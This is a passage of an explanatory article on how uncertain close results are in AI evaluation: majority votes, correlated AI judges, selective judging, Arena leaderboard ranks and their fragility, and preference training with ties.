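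That is the chance that yes is the model's more likely answer, not the chance that the tenant may sublet. According to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a high-confidence vote certifies only agreement with the model's most common answer. If the model misreads the lease and wrongly says yes 55% of the time, a vote of 1,000 samples will give the wrong answer about 99.9% of the time.

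In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 90 multiple-choice questions. Their voting method found the model's most common answer at least 95% of the time, but the answers it returned were correct only about 72% of the time. To learn how often an 11–9 winner is correct, a developer has to run the model on questions with known answers and check the ones that produce close votes.

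### Why twenty votes can be worth four

The 67% also assumes that the votes are independent. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, explain that separate runs on one fixed prompt are independent. But some systems generate the opening steps of the reasoning once and branch into many endings. If those opening steps favour yes, all twenty votes are more likely to be yes.

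A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 votes are equivalent to about 4.2 independent votes, and the 67% falls to a little under 60%. Even a million votes would be equivalent to no more than 5 independent ones, because they would all continue from the same opening.

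The problem with a panel is that different judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. In the same kind of calculation, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4 and 6 independent labels.

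The table shows how often the majority was right, excluding votes split among all three labels. The last column gives Kohli's estimate for judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors.

| Vote | Sentence pairs | Majority correct | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 91% | 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 63% | 99% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 65% | 94% |
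| 5–4 | 116 | 47% | 72% |

Labels that won 5–4 were right slightly less than half the time, though with 116 cases the margin of error is about 9 points. That is better than guessing among the three labels, but it's a poor basis for a verdict. The 7–2 result is more worrying, since few people would call that vote close.

Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found even stronger correlation in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their three votes were worth only about 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of effectively independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the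 majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. The panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%, so developers shouldn't choose judges for their independence alone.

Shared errors can also make a near tie between two systems look like a statistically significant win. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges compared 100 pairs of answers, giving 1,000 votes. A test that treated the votes as independent put the lead at 2.03 standard errors, just past the usual cutoff of 1.96. Counting each pair as a single observation reduced it to 1.52. In up to 28% of comparisons, only the first test found a significant lead.

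Reporting the vote count would at least show readers which verdicts were close. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues' *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a Microsoft test of how well chatbots read office files, uses three judges to check each answer against a list of expert-written claims, and two votes decide. Any two judges reach the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of the claims, so the third vote often matters. But the final score counts a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote.

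### Drawing more votes when the result is close

A fixed number of votes is wasteful for easy questions and often too small for hard ones. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced *adaptive sampling*, which repeats the flat-prior calculation after every vote. Sampling stops once the leader has more than a 95% chance of being the model's more likely answer or, in most of the paper's tests, after 40 votes. If the first four answers agree, sampling stops. At 11–9 the chance is 67%, so sampling continues. At 40 votes, the leader needs at least 26 to pass 95%.

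Across 17 sets of reasoning and coding problems, the method used about a third as many samples as fixed voting, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. But it was designed to save computation, and it handles near ties badly in two ways.

When it reaches the maximum, it returns the leader anyway, so a 21–19 vote, which gives the leader a 62% chance, produces the same bare answer as a 4–0 vote. A developer could easily change this by withholding the answer or printing the count.

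Checking after every vote also makes a convincing lead more likely to appear by chance. Suppose the model is equally likely to give either of two answers. There is a one in eight chance that the first four votes agree, which is enough to stop the sampling. Over 40 votes, the rule would declare a secure leader about 42% of the time. The 95% can still hold on average over many questions if most aren't close, but it doesn't hold for the near ties.

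Newer methods give a guarantee that holds whenever sampling stops. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, certify that an answer is the model's most common one, building on a 2025 method that required an outright majority. Huang and colleagues explain their own version, ASC-D, as a series of bets:

1. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and stakes a fixed fraction of it on the leading answer beating its rival.
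2. Each vote for the leader increases the gambler's money by that fraction, and each vote for the rival reduces it by the same fraction.
3. If the leader isn't really ahead, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20.
4. So sampling can stop at 20 dollars, with at most a 5% chance of certifying the wrong leader. (With more than two answers, the target is higher.)

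A gambler who started with one dollar and bet a tenth of their money on the majority side at even odds before each of the 20 votes would have 1.11 dollars after an 11–9 result. No other fixed fraction would have done better, so by this standard the result is almost no evidence.

The guarantee requires many more votes for near ties, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. In a simulation with four possible answers, *CITE*'s method needed an average of 72 votes when the top two were 40 points apart and 908 when they were 10 points apart. ASC-D reduced the 908 to 188 by using the probability the model gives to every possible answer, instead of only the answer it picks. This works only if the developer can see those probabilities and list the possible answers in advance.

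### The answer shown first

An AI judge comparing two answers may favour the one it sees first. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the first answer when tested on such comparisons, despite instructions to ignore the order.

Repeating the question with the answers in the same order makes this worse. Suppose answers X and Y are equally good, but the judge has a 70% chance of picking whichever comes first. With X always first, twenty votes would typically split 14–6 for X. The flat-prior calculation gives X a 96% chance of being the judge's preferred answer, so adaptive sampling would stop with X as the winner.

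The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and record a tie if the verdict changes. If the judge in this example decides independently each time, it picks X in both orders 21% of the time, picks Y in both 21% of the time and changes its verdict in the other 58%. Swapping removes X's advantage, but the method still names a winner between two equal answers 42% of the time. Asking several times in each order and adding up the votes would reduce that rate.

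Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, argue that ties cause most of the contradictions in judges' comparisons. A judge may call X and Y a tie, and Y and Z a tie, but prefer X to Z. They propose showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, adding up its probabilities for each outcome (win, loss or tie), and choosing the outcome with the largest total. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, contradictions fell from 15.2% to 4.4% of the sets of answers they examined. Agreement with human-checked comparisons also improved.

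The method is useful, but some of those contradictions are harmless. If a tie means that two answers are equal, X can't beat Z when both tie with Y. But if it means only that the judge found no clear winner, X may be slightly better than Y and Y slightly better than Z, and the two small differences may add up to one the judge can detect. Forcing a winner in the tied comparisons makes the results look more consistent but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

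The two orders also provide a measure of uncertainty. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages a judge's preference over both orders and accepts the verdict only if the average is far enough from even. With the limit on wrong verdicts set at 10%, the actual rate was 9.7% to 9.9%.

### Selective judging

*Selective judging* means accepting an AI judge's verdict only when its confidence passes a threshold chosen to keep errors below a stated limit. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version for judges that compare two answers. It works as follows:

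1. Collect a few hundred comparisons for which people have already chosen the better answer.
2. Have the AI judge decide each one, and record its confidence.
3. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the verdicts that pass it and how many of them disagree with the human majority.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck in a small sample.
5. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds the limit.
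6. For new comparisons, accept verdicts that pass the threshold. Send the others to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and withhold a verdict if no judge is confident enough.

The bound in the fourth step makes the test fairly demanding. Suppose the error limit is 10% and 200 verdicts pass a threshold. If 12 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 6% and the 95% upper bound is about 9.6%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 13 errors, it narrowly fails. For a limit of 1%, a threshold would need at least 299 labelled cases to pass, even with no errors.

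Jung and colleagues measure an AI judge's confidence by showing it a few choices made by one human annotator, asking for its preference, and repeating this with examples from other annotators. Confidence is low if the judge's preference changes depending on which annotator it is simulating. This worked much better than asking the judge how confident it was.

On pairs of summaries, the target was at least 90% agreement with the human majority. GPT-4 never met it when judging every pair. A chain of three models, from cheap to expensive, met it in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, in line with the promised 90%, but gave verdicts on only 55.7% of the pairs. GPT-4 alone, without the upper bound, gave verdicts on slightly more pairs, 57.7%, but met the target in fewer than half the trials.

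*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), by the *SCOPE* researchers, applies the idea to factual questions, where a judge decides whether an answer is correct. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web and judges the answer again, using a second threshold. If its confidence is still too low, it withholds a verdict. The table gives results for one small judge, Qwen3-8B, on an easier and a harder set of questions.

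| Error limit | TriviaQA: errors | TriviaQA: coverage | HotpotQA: errors | HotpotQA: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 63% | 5% | 4% |
| 15% | 14% | 91% | 13% | 49% |
| 20% | 16% | 100% | 18% | 74% |

Searching greatly increased coverage, which was only 5% without it at the 20% error limit on HotpotQA. The average error rate stayed within the limit for all four judges tested, and still did for Qwen3-8B three months later, when many search results had changed.

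The guarantee's proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs of thresholds for the one with the most coverage, and only a stricter variant corrects for this. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones. It limits the error rate only on average across accepted verdicts, so the least confident of them may be wrong much more often.

Badshah and colleagues leave out the cases without a verdict, but in real use people may have to decide them. Out of 1,000 HotpotQA answers, the 20% limit leaves 260 for people to review and about 133 wrong verdicts, while the 15% limit leaves 510 for review and about 64 wrong verdicts. If the reviewers make no mistakes, going from 20% to 15% takes between three and four extra reviews per error avoided, and going from 15% to 10% takes about seven. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how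 harmful a wrong verdict is compared with the effort of a review, as in Chow's rule.

### When several ratings are defensible

Selective judging needs human labels to establish which verdict is right. Under *rating indeterminacy*, more than one rating of the same item is reasonable, and the majority label hides this. For 28 of the 3,000 items in Kohli's three main tests, the hundred people had tied exactly, for example 49 to 49 with 2 votes for a third label, and the "correct" label was whichever one the software had counted first. Reversing all 28 labels changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points, but this check leaves out near-ties such as 51 to 47, which are hardly better evidence that one label is right.

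Scoring AI judges against the answer most people chose, when people had to pick one, can make a worse judge look better. Suppose a developer tests two judges on 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs one answer is clearly better, and in the other 40 both are fine. Judge P gets 58 of the clear pairs right and matches the human majority on 20 of the others, for a score of 78%. Judge Q gets only 50 of the clear pairs right but matches the majority on 30 of the others, for a score of 80%. The developer would choose Q, even though it made ten mistakes on the clear pairs and P made two. If people could instead mark every acceptable answer, P would score 98% and Q 90%.

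*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why good judges can disagree. Nineteen AI judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently when the order of the plans was swapped found plan A more insightful. They saw the same qualities but weighted them differently. Across the whole dataset, judges that chose different winners still agreed 86% of the time when comparing individual qualities. But they agreed only 64% of the time on factual accuracy, so some of their disagreements do have a right answer.

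Sending the workout plans to a human reviewer would produce a verdict, but it would mostly reflect what that reviewer happens to value. Jung and colleagues found that the cases their method withheld were largely ones that people also considered subjective, so much of the extra human work may go to questions of this kind. For someone choosing a plan, a short description is cheaper and more useful:

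> Plan B is more specific and plan A is more insightful. Nineteen AI judges split 11 to 8 on which is better overall.

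## Leaderboards that rank AI models by pairwise votes

Arena is a website that ranks AI models using votes from people rather than from AI judges, which often replace people because they are faster and cost less. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site under its original name, describes the procedure. A user asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site later became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard combined 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

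### From votes to scores

Arena uses the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two models' scores into the probability that users prefer one over the other. On its scale, which comes from chess ratings, a model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss, one with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead 51.4%. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

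Users can also vote for a tie. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that the site counts each win as two wins, and each tie as one win and one loss for each model. A tie is therefore worth half a win to both models and pulls their scores together.

Arena also publishes a version of the leaderboard that leaves ties out. Comparing the two versions suggests that ties make up almost a quarter of the votes on the leading models. Without ties, the gap between first and fourth place grows from 19 points to 24, but the margins of error also grow because there are fewer votes.

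Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it discards these comparisons if the user skips the vote, so every one that counts has a winner. Some of the people who skip presumably saw no difference, so leaving out these near ties probably exaggerates the gaps between models a little.

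### Ranks and rank spreads

Arena gives every score a 95% confidence interval. Under its old ranking rule, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place.

This rule favoured models with few votes. On 18 November 2026, one model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 1487 ± 4 from 41,402 votes, and another scored 1485 ± 10 from 3,995 votes. The old rule would have ranked the first 11th and the second 9th, because the second model's interval was wide enough to overlap those of higher-ranked models.

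In November 2025, Arena switched to giving each model a unique rank based only on its score, along with a *rank spread* that shows the uncertainty. The best rank in the spread comes from the old rule. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's interval. One of the two Moonshot models is now 20th, with a spread of 11 to 32, and the other is 24th, with a spread of 9 to 50.

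These are some of the leading places in Arena's table of 18 November:

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |

### A four-point lead

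Carbon and Argon, both from Google, were 4 points apart. If the errors in their scores are independent, the margin of error on the gap is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so Carbon could be anywhere from 7 points behind Argon to 15 points ahead. Someone with no earlier knowledge of the two models should give Carbon about a 76% chance of being the one users prefer.

Four days later, Arena (2026) put Carbon at the top of a redesigned page with a rating of 1,527, "7 points above rank 2". That line gave no margin of error, but a 7-point lead would still have been within the earlier margin of 11.

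The Chinese news site DoNews went further, reporting that Carbon, Argon and a third Google model, Neon, had taken the first three places (Yang, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, "Gemini 4 series sweeps Arena's top three"). Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points, so the sweep probably depended on a fraction of a point.

Yang also reported that the top model had changed twice in under two months, first when Argon overtook Claude Opus 5.5 and then when Carbon overtook Argon. Going by the scores of 18 November, the first change was real, since Argon led Opus 5.5 by 15 points with a margin of error of about 8, but the second may be noise.

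More votes would resolve the near tie very slowly. Even models with over 80,000 votes have margins of error of about 3 points, so the gap between two of them has a margin of about 4. At the pace of its first three weeks on the leaderboard, Carbon would need a year or more to collect that many votes, and Google will probably have replaced it by then.

The votes do support treating the two models as practically equal at everyday chat, for someone choosing a model who would care only if users' preferences split 55–45 or wider. A 55–45 split corresponds to a gap of 35 points, and the 90% interval for Carbon's lead, about −5 to 13, is well within 35 points in either direction. A 4-point lead means that users would prefer Carbon's answer about 506 times in 1,000, counting each tie as half.

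### Overlapping intervals

One model can have a clear lead over another even when their score intervals overlap, though people often treat such scores as tied. Suppose model A scores 1500 ± 8 and model B scores 1487 ± 8. The intervals run from 1492 to 1508 and from 1479 to 1495, so they overlap by 3 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points, which is smaller than A's 13-point lead.

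The overlap test goes wrong because it adds the two margins together, as if A's score were likely to be 8 points too high at the same time as B's was 8 points too low. That coincidence is rare when the errors are independent. Adding the margins works for a two-candidate poll, where the errors in the two shares are closely linked. On Arena, most of a model's votes come from battles with other opponents, so the errors in two models' scores should be much less closely linked. (The link still matters. If the errors in this example had a correlation below about −0.3, the 13-point lead would no longer be clear.)

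Arena's rank spreads use the overlap test. Carbon's spread extends to third place because its interval starts at 1516 and Muse Wonder's ends at 1517. But Carbon's lead over Muse Wonder is 15 ± 12, which excludes zero, so a spread of 1 to 2 would be more accurate.

### Why ties do not form groups

Suppose that models A, B and C score 1500, 1490 and 1480, each with a margin of error of 8. A leads B by 10 ± 11, and B leads C by the same amount, so both pairs are effectively tied. But A leads C by 20 ± 11, so A beats C even though both tie with B. The same pattern can occur in an AI judge's verdicts.

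No way of sorting these models into groups fits all three comparisons. Arena's old rule ranked A and B first and C second, which implies that B is better than C, but the votes don't show that. Putting all three in one group hides A's lead over C.

The same thing happens near the top of the real leaderboard. Muse Wonder leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 4 ± 8, and Opus 5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 6 ± 7, but Muse Wonder leads Opus 4.7 by 10 ± 7.

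Rank spreads handle this better than shared ranks, because each model has its own range. In the example, A's spread is 1–2, B's is 1–3 and C's is 2–3. But Arena adds that two models are tied if their spreads overlap. A and C could each be second, so they count as tied too. So do Carbon (1–3) and Claude Opus 5.5 (3–10), although their score intervals don't overlap and Carbon leads by 19 ± 12. A reader who wants to compare two models should ignore the spreads and calculate the margin of error on the difference between their scores.

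### How two votes changed first place

Huang and colleagues tested how far the leaderboard depends on a few votes. Their main dataset has 57,477 votes from 2023 and early 2024, when two versions of GPT-4 held the top places. Trying every possible set of votes to remove would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. Calculate the scores from all the votes.
2. Choose two models with similar scores, such as the first and second, and estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between them. A formula gives an approximate answer without recalculating the scores every time.
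3. Remove the few votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Recalculate the scores exactly and check whether the order has changed.

The method can miss a small set of votes whose removal would change the order, but its last step confirms every change it reports. Removing two votes, or 0.003%, swapped the order of the two GPT-4 models.

The second-placed model lost both votes to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b (43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent.

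Removing the right votes will change any near tie, so the two-vote result mainly confirms that the GPT-4 models were almost level. Removing votes at random had much less effect. The leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials that each removed a random 1% of the votes, or about 575.

The result for ranks based on intervals is harder to dismiss, because these ranks are supposed to allow for near ties. Removing 29 of the 57,477 votes, or 0.05%, let another model into the group that shared first place. Adding a model to the group is a smaller change than replacing the winner, but a rule that uses intervals still has a cutoff, and a change of only a few votes may bring in a model just outside the group. In a dataset of votes on AI search tools, changing the group took 25 votes, fewer than the 61 needed to change the model with the highest score.

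### Why the interval misses this

A confidence interval accounts only for variation from random sampling, which rarely leaves out exactly the votes that matter most, so it does not show how the ranking could change if those votes were removed.

Suppose models A and B meet 10,000 times, and A wins 5,100 to 4,900. A's lead of 200 votes just passes the usual 95% test. Removing 2% of the votes at random would take away about 102 of A's wins and 98 of B's, and the lead would barely change. Removing 200 of A's wins, which is also 2% of the votes, would eliminate the lead. Removing only five of A's wins would make the lead fail the test.

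The interval also relies on the votes being independent draws from one population of users and questions. Arena invites people to vote as often as they like, so one enthusiast with unusual tastes can supply many votes. The interval would have to be wider to account for this, whereas the removal test does not rely on the votes being independent draws from one population.

A ranking's fragility matters most if somebody might tamper with the votes. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of about 1.7 million, changed the top rankings. Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon looks just as vulnerable. If Carbon mostly faced opponents of similar strength, reversing about 25 of its 4,273 results would have removed that lead.

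*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test from removing votes to adding and reversing them. On nearly the same data, its method changed the top model by removing five votes, adding nine or reversing three. The method did not always find the smallest set of votes, since Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two.

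A stricter test required the lower-ranked model's interval to end up entirely above its rival's, which took about 13 times as many vote changes on average. Intervals therefore make it much harder for a few votes to create a clear winner, though in several datasets changing less than 5% of the votes was still enough.

Better questions and more careful voters may make rankings more stable. In MT-Bench, experts compared six models on 80 questions designed to tell models apart, and changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. That may simply reflect a larger gap at the top. The researchers also recommend asking voters how confident they are, so that hesitant votes would count for less than confident ones.

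### Intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model from comparisons between models. They count how many other models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. The remaining models could rank above or below it, so their number determines the width of the range. This method examines the gap between each pair of models, so it doesn't need the overlap test.

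The method also applies a stricter test when there are more models to compare, but Arena does not. For two equally good models with equal margins of error, Arena's overlap test wrongly finds a difference only about 0.6% of the time. But a model with 30 equally good rivals has up to a 17% chance of being wrongly separated from at least one of them. Arena's rule is therefore too strict for comparing two models, but it can be too lenient for ranking one model among many.

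Another common method, the *bootstrap*, recalculates the ranking many times from random resamples of the same data, but it is less reliable when models are exactly tied. If two models are equally good but one happens to do better in the original data, that model will also do better in most resamples. In simulated leaderboards with ties, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for Neuhof and Benjamini's method. LMArena has replaced the bootstrap with a formula for its score intervals, so the 66% figure does not apply directly to Arena's rank spreads.

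A model's rank can also vary from task to task, so Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a second range to predict where a model would rank on a new task similar to those already tested. Even a very precise leaderboard average can be a poor guide to a single task. Carbon and Argon are almost tied in everyday chat, but Yang reports that they ranked fourth and eleventh on Arena's leaderboard for agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks.

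### The case for a single order

Arena calls its order by score the "current best estimate" of the true ranking. That description is fair, and a single order is simple. Someone who must choose a model and has no other information should pick the top one, as a doctor might choose the treatment that did better in an inconclusive trial.

Most people do have other information, such as cost. On 22 November, Arena listed a median cost per task of 5 cents for Carbon and 3 cents for Argon. Readers who see only "first" and "second" may pay more for a difference that might not exist. If they knew that the 4-point lead has an 11-point margin, they might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

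The model in first place is also more likely than most to have been lucky. Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model and choose which one to release. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 8 points too high, which is twice Carbon's lead. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release, and those votes should gradually correct the error.

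Arena can keep the single order for people who need to pick, since it already publishes the spreads beside it. The claim that one model has beaten another needs more care, because journalists and developers repeat it without the table. For the contest on 18 November, an accurate announcement would have been:

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon lead Arena's text leaderboard, but the votes do not show which is better. Carbon is 4 points ahead, with a margin of error of 11.

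## Training on preference pairs with no clear winner

Arena's voters can call a tie, but annotators who compare answers to produce training data often have to pick a winner. A developer shows an annotator a prompt and two answers, and the annotator's choice produces a *preference pair*, which is the two answers with a label marking the preferred one.

HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of more than 160,000 preference pairs, includes a request for help with an outdoor running routine. The two answers were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The annotator picked the first, and the dataset records it simply as the winner. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses this pair to show how close some choices are. Ten models trained to predict people's choices scored the answers 0.0027 points apart on average,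 while the gap typically varied by 0.22 from one model to another.

Developers train on such pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), they train the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Both methods usually use the Bradley–Terry model, the formula Arena uses for its rankings.

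### From a label to a score gap

If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the formula is:

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%. (On Arena's scale, that would be a lead of about 17 points.) Training then adjusts the scores to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly they predict the labels. If the annotator chose A, the loss is:

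loss = −ln(probability that a person prefers A) = ln(1 + e^(−d))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training on preference pairs as logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' scores, and warns that labels may become noisy when the answers are too similar.

The loss is 0.644 at a score gap of 0.1, 0.313 at a gap of 1, and 0.049 at a gap of 3. It never reaches zero, so training on a single label always pushes the gap wider. The strength of this push is one minus the predicted probability. At a gap of 0.1 the push is 0.475, nearly the same as the 0.5 when the scores are equal.

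Many independent labels on the same pair would balance out. Suppose 40 annotators compare A and B, and 21 of them choose A. At a gap of 0.1, the 21 labels for A each push the scores apart with a strength of 0.475, and the 19 labels for B each push them together with a strength of 0.525. Each side totals 9.975, so the gap stays at 0.1, the correct gap for a 52.5% preference. A single label has no opposing label to balance it, and there is a 47.5% chance that it favours B, in which case training pushes the gap the wrong way.

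Developers have a good reason to collect one label per pair anyway. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that generating more answers is fairly cheap but human labels are expensive. A budget for 10,000 labels can cover 10,000 different pairs with one label each, but only 1,000 pairs with ten labels each.

Labels on different pairs can also cancel out if the model treats the pairs as alike. If half of the annotators who see an answer opening with "Sure" prefer it and half don't, the model should learn that the word makes no difference. The labels won't cancel out if a large model memorises individual pairs, or if undecided annotators break ties in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If undecided annotators tend to pick the more confident answer, thousands of near ties will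 teach the model to sound confident.

Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give a formula for the ideal result of DPO:

final odds of A over B = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of people who prefer A, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a model that was equally likely to write A or B becomes 2.7 times as likely to write A as B if 52.5% of people prefer A, and 58 times as likely if 60% do. So training on even perfectly measured preferences can make a model nearly always give an answer that 40% of people like less.

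### Adding a tie to the formula

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for an annotator who says "tie". Statisticians had extended it to include ties by 1970. Write a for e raised to A's score and b for e raised to B's score, so that the Bradley–Terry probability becomes a / (a + b). The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, uses:

probability that A wins = a / (a + νb)

probability of a tie = (ν² − 1)ab / [(a + νb)(b + νa)]

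The Davidson model, from 1970, uses:

probability that A wins = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

probability of a tie = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

The number ν sets how common ties are. Suppose A and B both score 0, so a and b are both 1. In the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, A and B each win with probability 1/4 and tie with probability 1/2. The Davidson model gives the same probabilities with ν = 1, which is why Chen and colleagues chose these two values.

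The models differ once the scores do:

| Score gap | Bradley–Terry: A, B | Rao–Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 0.1 | 52.5%, 47.5% | 27%, 50%, 23% | 26%, 50%, 24% |
| 3 | 95%, 5% | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge can't perceive a difference below some threshold and declares a tie. Davidson wanted the odds of a win against a loss to stay equal to the ratio of the two items' strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

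If annotators perceive ties as Rao and Kupper assumed, forcing them to choose distorts the scores even with unlimited labels. Liu and colleagues calculate the distortion for annotators who pick either option with equal probability when they see a tie. With ν = 3, a true gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.075, a gap of 1 to 0.77 and a gap of 5 to 4.5. Dropping the ties instead enlarges a gap of 0.1 to 0.15, though under the Davidson model dropping them does not distort the scores.

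The shrinkage is less alarming than it sounds, because it keeps the answers in the same order and the smaller gap correctly predicts what people do when they have to choose. But it means that scores from datasets with and without a tie option aren't on the same scale.

### Discarding close pairs or labelling them as ties

Developers usually discard close pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO only on pairs in which the chosen answer was "better" or "significantly better" than the other. For Qwen2, Alibaba's developers had a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers, which also avoids near ties.

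Chen and colleagues tested this practice on machine translation. A model produced 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, and software scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the "winner". This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Ordinary DPO produced worse translations when trained on both kinds of pairs than when trained on clear pairs alone. A test on summaries had the same result, so there is some evidence for discarding close pairs, as some developers do.

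But the models trained only on clear pairs handled near ties very badly. The researchers gave each model new pairs, half of them clear and half tied, and used the Rao–Kupper formula to sort them by the model's score gaps. These are the results with β at 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Spread of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 13.2 |
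| Ordinary DPO, tied pairs added with a forced winner | 72% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, tied pairs labelled as ties | 75% | 72% | 1.3 |

The spread is the standard deviation. A gap of 13 means odds of more than 400,000 to 1, so the model trained on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a probability close to 0 or 1, even though the two translations in each pair were almost equally good. Nothing in its training showed that small differences in quality should produce small gaps.

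In this experiment, training without any close pairs made the model far more overconfident than training on close pairs with arbitrary winners. A single label pushes its pair apart, but the model barely widened the gaps on the tied pairs during training, probably because thousands of nearly random labels pushed in different directions.

Labelling the pairs as ties worked best overall. A tie label pushes the two scores together, so the model can learn from a pair that has no clear winner. The translations were about as good as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs, and the model stayed closer to its starting behaviour. The Davidson version did about as well. However, the Rao–Kupper model recognised 75% of clear pairs instead of 87%. This drop may not matter to a developer who only wants good translations, but it does matter if the developer also uses the model's scores to judge translations.

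The ties in this test came from a scoring program. Liu and colleagues instead asked AI models whether the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama 3 70B marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 72B marked 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2% of the dataset. On Arena, almost a quarter of the votes on leading models are ties. The share of ties evidently depends a great deal on who is asked and how.

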